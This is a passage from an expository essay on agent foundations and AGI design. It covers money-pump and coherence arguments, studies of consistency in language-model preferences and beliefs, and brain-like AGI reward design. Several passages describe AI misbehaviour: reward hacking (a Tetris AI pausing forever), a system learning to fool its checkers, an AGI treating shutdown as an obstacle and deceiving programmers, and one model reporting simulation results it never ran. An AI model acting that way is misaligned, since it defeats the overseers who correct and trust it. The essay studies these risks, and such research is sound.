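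So far HRAD seems to have done little harm of this kind, at least compared with other safety research. In August 2026 the researcher Richard Ngo published a retrospective on the field. One part, *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI over the previous decade, through a pragmatic style of work that helped the three leading AGI companies. In the discussion of another part, *What just happened*, a defender of MIRI said that its plan had failed gracefully. MIRI had begun with theory instead of spending large amounts of money and computing power on systems that nobody understood, so its failure to produce the theory had few other consequences. Other participants saw a tension in this defence, because if new concepts drive science forward, a successful theory of agents would have advanced AI too.

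### The programme in 2025 and 2026

MIRI no longer expects the theory to be ready in time. According to its *Research* page, alignment was its main focus for most of its history, but in 2024 it announced that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed before a catastrophe. Alignment is now a fairly small part of MIRI's work, and it mainly tries to persuade policy-makers to halt the development of increasingly general AI.

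Several researchers in agent foundations, as this field is now usually called, left MIRI and had no obvious place to go. In a discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one participant said that the AFFINE network had applied for funding on behalf of several former members but had received relatively little, and that individuals still seemed likely to apply separately. Related theoretical work continues elsewhere, including that of Wyeth, Hutter and Kosoy, described in the second section.

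People who took part in the programme disagree about its value. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, an early contributor whose result MIRI's researchers used in a paper on cooperation saw little connection between the field and aligning the AIs that companies are now developing. He still loved the work as mathematics and philosophy, but didn't want anyone to oversell it.

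MIRI's change of direction is evidence about how long the theory would take, but MIRI has not said that designers can do without it. Someone who accepts all of Dewey's premises but believes that the description of good reasoning is decades away should want nobody to build an AGI in the meantime. MIRI now proposes an international agreement to stop the most dangerous development until it can proceed without risking extinction. Someone who rejects the premise about small mistakes, or who trusts the alternatives Dewey preferred, has much less reason to wait.

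## Whether good reasoning has a precise theory

MIRI's comparison between AI and rocketry works only if theorists can discover something like calculus for reasoning. A normative design depends on the same discovery, so if every theory of good reasoning is bound to be vague, waiting longer will not give its builders a theory precise enough to use.

In September 2018 Richard Ngo gave the name "realism about rationality" to the belief that a precise theory of good reasoning exists. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* repeats his description of it as a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, and the same formula works for a ball or a planet. Evolutionary fitness, roughly how well an organism tends to survive and reproduce, is just as important in biology, but no short equation gives a moth's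 fitness from its basic traits. A moth's fitness depends on its colour, its sense of smell, the local birds, the bark of the nearby trees and much else.

Realists tend to expect that there is an ideal decision theory, and a correct degree of belief for any given evidence, even for a reasoner with limited computing power. Ngo was sceptical. He argued that AIXI is not the simple, powerful theory realists hope for, because a brute-force search through all programs explains intelligence about as well as particle physics explains animals. He has since come to hold something close to the view he was criticising. People on both sides still disagree about what exactly the dispute is.

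### How to lose three dollars

The main argument for realism is that agents with inconsistent preferences can lose things they value and get nothing in return. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, he prefers the one with less sugar. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three. So he prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

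Suppose he has cup A and will pay 1 dollar for any swap he likes. In what is called a money pump, he pays to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He now has the cup he started with and 3 dollars less, and he is willing to make the same trades again.

This version fails if he can look ahead. If he knows there will be exactly three offers, he can see that he would accept the last one and end up with A, 3 dollars poorer. So at the second offer he is choosing between that outcome and keeping C, having paid only 1 dollar. He keeps C, which he prefers to the cup he started with, and nobody has exploited him.

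Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The drinker has A, and knows in advance that he will hear these three, each one only if he refuses the one before:

1. Pay 1 dollar to keep A and end the trading.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

He would accept the third offer, because he prefers C to A. If he refused the second offer, he would therefore end up with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would accept the second. If he refused the first, he would then end up with B. He prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so he pays. He could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. He reasoned correctly at each step, so the fault must lie in his preferences. In a longer version, he pays more than a million dollars.

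Avoiding cycles is only part of what expected utility theory requires. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
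- **Independence.** If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other 50% brings the same thing in both cases. The same holds for other probabilities.
- **Continuity.** If Y ranks between X and Z, the agent prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

Gustafsson offers money pumps for the first three. For continuity he offers only a near money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. Paying may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss.

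### Who offers the trades?

Gustafsson argues that being rational should not depend on luck, so preferences that would force a bad choice in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. He does not claim that anyone is likely to meet such a trader. This is a reasonable way to argue about what rationality requires, but people who want to predict or design an AGI need to know whether inconsistency will actually harm it. Few traders prepare sequences of offers to fit one agent's preferences, and a capable machine could refuse to deal with those who do.

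Inconsistent preferences can cause losses even when no trader exploits them. A delivery robot that preferred loading bay A to B, B to C, and C to A would drive in circles until its battery ran out. Its developers would notice and correct the cycle. Developers therefore have reason to remove inconsistencies that waste resources in situations a machine often meets, but much less reason to reconcile preferences it never acts on.

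*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) makes a more basic objection. Writers on AI safety had long cited "coherence theorems", according to which any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some way it cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about such strategies. The theorems about Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps do concern such strategies, but they are arguments with disputable assumptions, not theorems.

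Thornley's main target is completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Philosophers call this kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and it is incompatible with completeness.

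An agent with this gap can lose money. It swaps the egg for the album, since it does not prefer the egg. It then pays a dollar to swap the album back for the egg, since it does not prefer the album to the egg at that price either, and ends up with the egg and a dollar less. Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Under this rule the agent keeps the album, because paying a dollar for the egg is worse than keeping the egg for free, which it has already turned down. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices, the rule never makes it act against a preference.

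Gustafsson accepts that nothing forces the agent to make both swaps. But he assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still available to the agent, whereas Thornley's rule also depends on the options the agent has given up. Philosophers can dispute whether following this rule is rational, but an engineer could still program it into a machine that remembers its past options. I see no reason to think such a machine would be less capable.

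If preferential gaps are allowed, much of Gustafsson's case for expected utility theory fails, because his arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. His argument against cyclic preferences is unaffected because it does not rely on that assumption.

*Summary*, Harris's outline of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, lists three claims that would together let us predict how an advanced AI will behave: that it will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict agents that maximise expected utility. Even if all the money pumps worked, the third claim would be doubtful too, because the axioms hardly restrict what an agent values. A person who spends 3 dollars swapping cups of coffee has got something for his money if he enjoys the swapping. Gustafsson answers that two outcomes should count as different only if it is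 rational to care about the difference, but then someone has to decide what it is rational to care about.

The larger gap for a designer is that a machine also needs a method of reasoning, which consistent preferences don't provide. The coffee drinker's choices violate the axioms, but the axioms don't specify which hypotheses a machine should consider or how long it should think. A realist needs a precise theory of those things too.

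### The case for messiness

Jessica Taylor's collection of intuitions about AI safety includes Paul Christiano's intuition that there are reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be messy. The minds of people and animals look messy, and so do neural networks, the closest imitation of them so far. A realist can reply that people do well at quantum physics and other subjects that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that they have found something general. Ngo's original answer was that an animal can also thrive in a new environment, but this doesn't make its fitness any easier to describe precisely.

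Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, makes the objection more specific. According to Issa Rice's *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, the post on which Rice and Manheim based their later article, Shah thinks that MIRI's theories will always be relatively imprecise, and that people cannot build two or more levels on top of an imprecise theory. Here, machine learning methods would be built on a theory of reasoning, and an AGI on those methods. Physics supports many levels, since engineers make transistors, then circuits, then whole computers. Economics and psychology support fewer. As a rough illustration, if conclusions are 99.9% reliable at each level and errors are independent, three levels together are 99.7% reliable. At 90% per level, the figure falls to about 73%.

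A commenter on Rice's post argued instead that a precise theory is useful when people can estimate its error. Moving to a higher level of abstraction always loses some accuracy, even in physics, but physicists can calculate how much. Economists sometimes do better with a model that assumes people are perfectly rational than with a more realistic one, because they have some idea of how wrong that assumption is. On this view, a normative theory could be useful for an AGI that only approximates it, if the designers could measure how far the AGI departs from the theory. The Monte Carlo version of AIXI shows how hard that is, because its designers replaced some parts with rules that had no guaranteed limit on their error.

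Demski argues for theory without relying on realism. He has written that he does not think there is "a true rationality out there in the world", a true decision theory, or even a true notion of intelligence. He works on the subject because he is still confused about it, and he thinks AI safety research is fairly hopeless while people are so confused about the things that words like "agency" describe. A theory could help reduce this confusion without being the only correct one.

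Demski's deconfusion argument would justify the research even if nobody ever found a precise theory. But the builders of a normative design need a precise theory and a way to use it to align an AGI, because reduced confusion alone is not enough to derive a machine from.

### Do capable models have consistent preferences?

If inconsistent choices leave a system worse off, systems might become more consistent as they become more capable, even when nobody designs them to. To test this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 large language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and then looked for the utilities that best explained each model's choices.

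Answers varied from one attempt to the next, so they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the chance of choosing x over y as:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more its preferences resemble those of an agent with a utility function.

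The fit improved as models grew. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from a model that tossed a coin for every answer. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

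This is evidence for a weak form of realism, since consistency increased without anyone programming it in. But it doesn't show that the models' values are good, because GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones. The larger models also became more like people in a way that expected utility theorists usually consider a defect. Their valuation of future money fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Suppose a payment n months away is worth its amount divided by (1 + 0.5n). An agent prefers $100 now to $120 next month, which is worth only $80 to it. But it prefers $120 in 13 months, worth $16, to $100 in 12 months, worth about $14.30. If it applies the same curve again a year later, it will take the $100 instead, a reversal that never happens with an exponential curve.

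Consistent rankings do not guarantee consistent amounts, either. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay $8 for a mug and $5 for a pen should be indifferent between keeping the mug and trading it for the pen plus $3. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' answers.

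Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The prompts came in 8,400 pairs, with one prompt offering an outcome the model had ranked high and the other an outcome it had ranked low. A panel of language models compared the two pieces of writing from each pair without knowing which outcome each was written for.

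The models' work for the outcome they preferred won 51.2% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. They could do better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort beat work done with the ordinary prompt in 76.8% of comparisons. They also responded to outcomes, since their work got worse when winning would fund something generally recognised as harmful. But a utility function that predicted their choices almost perfectly did not predict their effort.

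### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A system could also be coherent in the sense that it makes the same mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, and mostly variance if it picks different answers at random. Incoherence here means variance divided by total error. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

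The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that very capable AIs may cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal.

Their measure can be misleading. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.05 and 0.08. The large model makes far fewer errors and is less random, but its incoherence is 62%, compared with 25% for the small model. RobertM complains in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the publicity switched between this technical meaning of “incoherence” and the ordinary one. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, apologised for the hasty blog post and clarified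 that the measure is separate from how total error changes and from how consistent a model is when it succeeds.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment does not settle the conclusion. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones were still substantially more incoherent. This comparison controls for difficulty, but an attempt might also run long because it has already gone wrong. Their results are a good reason to doubt that capability always brings consistency, but weaker evidence about whether a more capable AI will have a stable goal.

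### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

Beliefs provide a stricter test than preferences, because Bayes' rule determines exactly how far evidence should move them. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that models gave to different continuations of a text. One example is how much the remark "I prefer reading social observers" changed a model's odds of naming Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare as a favourite author. They compared this change with the one that Bayes' rule required, given the probability that the model assigned to the remark for each favourite author.

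The correlation between the two was higher in larger models. It ranged from about 0.48 for a small version of GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network). But every model changed its odds too little in response to evidence. Evidence that should have quadrupled the Qwen model's odds would typically only have doubled them. These were fairly small models without the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

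A Bayesian must also be unable to predict which way its beliefs will move. If it is 70% sure of something today, its probability tomorrow might be 90% or 50%, but the average of the possibilities has to be 70%. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Falck and colleagues in which language models broke this rule.

More recent models do much better when they can write out their reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein families and gave models the exact probability of every test result for each family. The models had to update their beliefs after each of six experiments. Without written reasoning, all five models ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. The three models that could write out their reasoning came very close to the exact answer when they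 did so, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal Bayesian throughout.

In a harder version, no formula gave the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and described a suitable simulation, but then reported results without running it. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal.

### Coherent behaviour and its causes

We can learn little from these successes about how the models reason internally. Gemini got the right answer much as a student would, by recalling Bayes' rule and calculating, and a student who can do this in an exam may still ignore the rule in daily life.

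Filbry and colleagues found a similar split when they asked models for probabilities of future events. An agent that gives one outcome a 60% chance and the only alternative 50% will pay $1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly $1. When the researchers asked about related events in separate conversations, most sets of answers contained an inconsistency that a bookmaker could exploit this way. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. The models could keep new answers consistent with earlier ones in the same conversation, but their answers across conversations did not seem to come from one stable set of beliefs.

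Looking inside a model helps only partly. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear formulas to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and for larger models these were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. The internal activity therefore contains information about the utilities, but the model may not use that information to decide. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures models' internal beliefs separately from their stated beliefs, and attributes failures in games to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions.

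The consistency may also come from human writing rather than from a general law of reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities grew more alike as the models got larger, and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause. Money pumps could at most explain why each model's preferences are consistent, not why different models have similar preferences.

Filbry and colleagues' other task, a game of twenty questions about animals, shows what the precise theory leaves out. Nobody supplied a list of hypotheses, and Bayes' rule does not specify which animals a player should think of. The researchers had each model keep a shortlist and revise it after every answer, which they acknowledged departs from strict Bayesian updating. They could check the model's beliefs only against its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. The theory of reasoning is as exact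 as the physics of momentum once someone has listed the hypotheses and their probabilities, but nobody has an equally exact theory of how to draw up the list. AIXI avoids the problem only by including every program.

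## The argument for a cognitively inspired design first

People routinely come up with hypotheses without an exact theory of how to do it. A child playing twenty questions can think of an otter without searching through every possible program. People who favour a cognitively inspired design see this as a reason to start with the human mind, which already does much of what the normative theories leave out.

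The case for a cognitively inspired design combines three claims, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. The first is that the human mind proves such a design can work. The second is that people can predict and train a mind that resembles their own. The third is that if a machine is built from separate modules, engineers can inspect them one at a time.

### What the human mind proves

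*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, starts from the observation that people are the only agents known to have general intelligence. People cope with new kinds of situations, usually explore without killing themselves, work out what a speaker means, and cooperate. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that researchers should rely much more on what they know about animals and people when forming expectations of how safe an AGI can be.

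A cognitively inspired design has an advantage in feasibility because billions of working brains exist, while no animal or machine carries out AIXI's calculation. But builders can't tell from the existence of a brain which of its features they need to copy.

In *Two subsystems*, part of his introductory series on brain-like AGI, which he revised in January 2026, Steven Byrnes argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are random early in life and become useful through experience. If so, builders would need to copy a learning procedure rather than everything an adult knows. Byrnes thinks someone could plausibly work out this procedure within a decade or two. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he forecasts superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time.

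The human example is also relevant to safety, because some people are kind. Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if people cannot, the situation is hopeless anyway.

Mineault and colleagues are warier of copying the whole human mind. Human beings fight wars, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. Choosing an exemplary mind, such as Gandhi's, would raise hard questions about identity and values, and even identical twins can lead very different lives. The researchers therefore recommend copying selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to understand other minds, and leaving out known faults. This is sensible, but it gives up part of the original argument, because we have no historical record of how a mind with only some human features behaves.

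### Reasoning about a machine as if it were a person

Safety researchers often warn against anthropomorphism, or expecting a machine to behave like a person. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly argue that neuromorphic AGI is an exception. If its builders have copied the essential computations of human thought, the machine resembles people for a known reason, so what psychologists know about people is evidence about the machine.

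Critics had called neuromorphic AGI especially dangerous because nobody could verify what it would do. Jilk and his co-authors reply that nobody can verify this for any AGI, since the world is unpredictable and no program can calculate every consequence of an action before taking it. People can at least compare a neuromorphic system with human beings. This reply works against anyone who demands proof, but less well against MIRI's Nate Soares, who did not require proof of safety and wanted designers to understand why their system should work.

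The four base their safety proposals on drives, which are motives a creature has before it has any concepts, such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company. They suggest that a machine may need social drives to develop human cognitive abilities. A child who took no interest in faces or voices, for example, would have trouble learning to speak. If they are right, builders could not give a machine these abilities without also making it somewhat sociable. Their suggestion conflicts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.

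They also want drives that can be satisfied, as hunger can. Suppose the first unit of something is worth 1 to a machine, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and so on, and the effort of getting each unit subtracts 0.1. The machine stops after four, because the fifth is worth only 0.0625. If every unit were worth 1, it would never stop, which is how a machine told to make paperclips ends up using the whole world as raw material. Satiation reduces this danger but does not remove it, because a machine that stops at four units may still gain by preventing others from taking them.

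The last part of the plan is upbringing. The system would grow up among people who treated it well and set good examples.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, agree with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and conclude that good goals will not emerge by themselves as a system becomes more intelligent. High-functioning sociopaths are evidence for this conclusion. Byrnes has known a couple of them very well, and says that they understood the world, themselves and language. He accepts that an AGI might need an innate tendency to pay attention to people, at least early in its training. But sociopaths seem to manage by paying attention to people without caring about them.

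Seth Herd, one of the four, has since given up the paper's optimistic conclusions, which he says he only half endorsed at the time as a compromise with his co-authors. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he still accepts much of the paper's logic, but argues that a human-like AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer. He adds that even if it did, people behave well only within a particular kind of society, and an AGI would not live in one as an equal.

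Herd now compares AGI with people mainly as a warning. People are competent, goal-directed, unpredictable and sometimes deceptive, and are dangerous roughly in proportion to their abilities. He puts the share of sociopaths and psychopaths at 5% to 10% of the population, but does not blame atrocities on them alone. Ordinary people also take part, either because they persuade themselves that the victims deserve it or because their families would suffer if they refused. An AGI with normal human drives might do the same.

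In *Two paths forward*, another part of his series, Byrnes rejects the tempting idea that AGI safety requires only a loving human family. Parents can often shape how a child behaves at home, he points out, but once the child has lived for years in a distant city, other habits may suit it better, whether the parents like them or not. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning after it left its makers' supervision. Over time its behaviour would depend on its innate drives and its environment, and very little on its childhood.

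### The danger of half a copy

Bostrom had already warned that a partial copy might have human abilities without human safeguards. Eth makes his argument by comparing three routes to AGI. The first two, whole brain emulation and neuromorphic AGI, start from the brain. The third is "de novo" AGI, which programmers build from the ground up. This category is broader than normative design because it includes extensions of ordinary machine learning as well as agents like AIXI.

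Bostrom considered neuromorphic AGI the least safe of the three. It would be messier than a de novo design and therefore harder to align with any chosen values. Unlike an emulation of a compassionate person, it also would not automatically be compassionate.

Eth combines these two effects in a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. As a design becomes more brain-like, its messiness makes it less safe. Human values make it safer, but a design gains them mainly when it is a nearly complete copy of the brain. The curve is therefore J-shaped, with emulation at the top and neuromorphic AGI near the bottom. Eth drew it from these arguments, not data, so its exact shape is a guess. If it is even roughly right, making a design somewhat more brain-like could make it more dangerous.

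Eth and Bostrom disagree about which of the other two routes should come first. Bostrom seems to prefer de novo AGI, because it will eventually be the most powerful kind and humanity will have to survive its arrival in any case. Developing emulation first adds another dangerous transition. Eth answers that emulations could make the later transition safer. Let e be the chance that emulation leads to catastrophe, d the chance that de novo AGI does if ordinary people build it, and d′ the chance if emulations build it. Emulation first is the safer order when:

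(1 − e)(1 − d′) > 1 − d

Suppose that e is 5% and d is 30%. If emulations reduce the risk from de novo AGI to 20%, the chance of surviving both transitions is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%, compared with 70% for going straight to de novo AGI. If they reduce it only to 28%, the chance is 0.95 × 0.72, or about 68%, so going straight to de novo AGI is safer.

Eth expects the reduction to be large. People could choose intelligent and ethical candidates to emulate, and psychologists could screen the results. Because the emulations would run fast, they would have more time to solve the alignment problem and could supply far more examples of human judgement for an AI to learn from. Minor copying errors might be tolerable because brains are resilient. An unsafe emulation would also be easier to stop than an unsafe de novo AGI, since seven billion minds of human ability already existed and none had taken over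 the world.

Some of these advantages depend on who pays for the emulations. In Robin Hanson's scenario, companies copy whichever workers are most profitable. Hanson expects these workers to be smart, careful and law-abiding, but he also expects fierce economic competition. Eth acknowledges that such competition could lead firms to neglect safeguards when they develop de novo AGI.

Research towards emulation also risks producing the wrong kind of AGI. It teaches people about the brain, and they might learn enough to build a neuromorphic AGI before they could copy a whole person. Eth hopes that better nanoscale probes would favour emulation, but the same probes would show how neural circuits work, which is what designers of neuromorphic AGI need to know. Eth's case for emulation therefore offers little support for copying only part of the mind.

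### A learning part and a steering part

To work out what a partial copy of the human brain would want, Byrnes first divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem learns from scratch and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem is the remaining 10% or less, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It consists of many specific rules that evolved and are encoded in the genome, such as getting goosebumps when cold.

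*Two subsystems* illustrates the division with a mouse. An expanding dark blob overhead often means that a bird is attacking, so mice have an innate circuit that makes them run. The genome can't connect this circuit to the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and no gene can specify in advance which neurons will represent a bird. The mouse therefore needs a second, innate visual system in its brainstem, and people have both systems too.

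The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. A person considering a plan, such as going out for cake, guesses how rewarding it will be. If the guess is favourable, the person carries out the plan, and the actual reward from the Steering Subsystem corrects the guess for next time. Humans and squirrels may have similar learning procedures, but squirrels get rewards for burying nuts in autumn and humans for winning other people's respect. Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified. *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, praises his account as a remarkable synthesis. The researcher who wrote it had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals.

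Byrnes argues that intelligence depends mostly on a large Learning Subsystem. The telencephalon, which roughly corresponds to the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. These figures give this claim some support, but we can't tell from a handful of species how much each part of the brain contributes to intelligence.

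The builders of a brain-like AGI would have to decide which drives to include. They would probably need curiosity, because a machine that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. They would not need sympathy, guilt or a sense of fairness, since sociopaths can be intelligent without them. They could also add drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. So Byrnes expects builders to produce human-like intelligence with radically non-human motives unless somebody works out how the social drives function and persuades builders to include them.

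### Which reward would make it care about people?

A brain-like AGI's source code would have a place for a reward function, where programmers could put anything they liked. *The technical alignment problem*, a later part of the series, describes two ways they could fail.

One mistake is to reward the wrong thing. According to an old story, a Soviet shoe factory received a bonus for the number of shoes it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny ones. An AI playing Tetris learned to survive forever by pausing the game.

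The machine can also learn the wrong goal even when people reward it correctly. Suppose people reward it for telling the truth and check everything it says without ever making a mistake. "Tell the truth" and "say what the checkers will accept" would earn exactly the same reward, so the machine might learn either goal. The difference would appear only when it became able to fool the checkers.

An article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter suggests studying how the brain grasps the intention behind an ambiguous instruction, so that AI can do what people mean and not just what they say. But Byrnes, like MIRI, argues that a system can understand what its programmers meant without wanting the same thing. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens reveal that they created humanity and intended people to eat their children. People would understand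 this intention but would still fight to stop the aliens from correcting the mistake.

When a reward proves faulty, today's developers switch the system off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and to keep producing impressive results, until a system can plan well enough to treat its own shutdown as another obstacle and to deceive its programmers, as MIRI also feared. The comparatively good behaviour of large language models does not reassure him, because he attributes it to their having learned mainly by imitating people, which is not how a brain-like AGI would learn.

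Nobody knows what reward would make such a system care about people. One of the two approaches in *Two paths forward* is to find out how human social drives work, edit them, and install the result in an AGI. *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, an earlier post, sketches the mechanism, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what would happen if someone used it.

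Byrnes concentrates on two drives. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend thinks well of oneself, and over time this produces pride, helpfulness and respect for social norms. People also have reversed versions of these drives, which make them enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights with enemies, but Byrnes would leave those out.

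These drives differ from nearly all rewards in current AI research, which depend only on visible results, such as whether a program wins at chess. *Reward Function Design* argues that the brain's social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, so the brain must have some crude way to interpret its own learned neural network. Byrnes believes that rewarding only visible behaviour always leads to badly misaligned AGIs, a bold claim that he defends elsewhere. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that researchers have thought too narrowly about what a reward function could look like.

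Sympathy alone would be dangerous. An AGI that wanted only to make people feel pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward prevents this in people, because they take pride in respecting what others want. The two drives would need the right balance, and he doesn't know what that balance is.

A balance of drives that works in people might fail in a more powerful machine. Suppose a machine scores each action as s × pleasure + approval, where s is the strength of its sympathy. Helping a man as he asks gives 10 units of pleasure and 20 of approval, while drugging him gives 100 units of pleasure and −50 of approval. With s at 0.5, helping scores 25 and drugging scores 0. Then the machine invents a drug that is ten times as pleasant. Drugging now scores 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450, so the machine prefers it. Its drives are the same, but it has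 an option that no person with those drives ever had. Real drives may not combine by addition, but builders would have to show that theirs did not fail this way.

Byrnes discusses three other failures. An AGI might extend its sympathy too narrowly and treat people the way people treat bacteria, or too widely and spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also respect social norms at every step while gradually shifting them towards the outcome it wants.

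The failure Byrnes finds hardest to assess concerns power. People may be honest partly because they might get caught, and a sufficiently capable AGI would know that it wouldn't get caught. But he observes that people sometimes care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither is going to catch them. He also worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, and concludes that he mainly takes pride in being honest. He thinks such motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way.

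An AGI that simply seeks the approval of people it admires will probably learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because seeming honest immediately affects how people react. The two would look the same from the outside. Byrnes has more hope for an AGI that innately hates being confused and comes to take pride in working things out and explaining them truthfully. He admits that this sounds convoluted and that he may like it because it resembles him.

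Byrnes does not recommend building such a machine. He writes for a scenario in which attempts to stop AI development have failed, and someone has already discovered how the cortex produces intelligence, has built a ruthless AGI, and wants to know what reward function to give it. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, and says he is looking for plans that are merely "doomed" as opposed to "super-doomed".

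### Inspecting the parts

Even if nobody can guarantee good motives in advance, engineers might be able to check for them by looking inside the machine. Mineault and colleagues include cognitive architectures in their roadmap partly for this reason. Soar and ACT-R rely largely on rules, but Mineault and colleagues would scale up Bayesian models of human thought, using large trained networks and probabilistic programming. A probabilistic program describes how a situation might have arisen, including the chance of each step, and the computer reasons backwards from what it observes to the likely causes. They hope this will produce a simulation of the human mind with the properties that make people safe, as well as better ways to verify that a system is working as intended.

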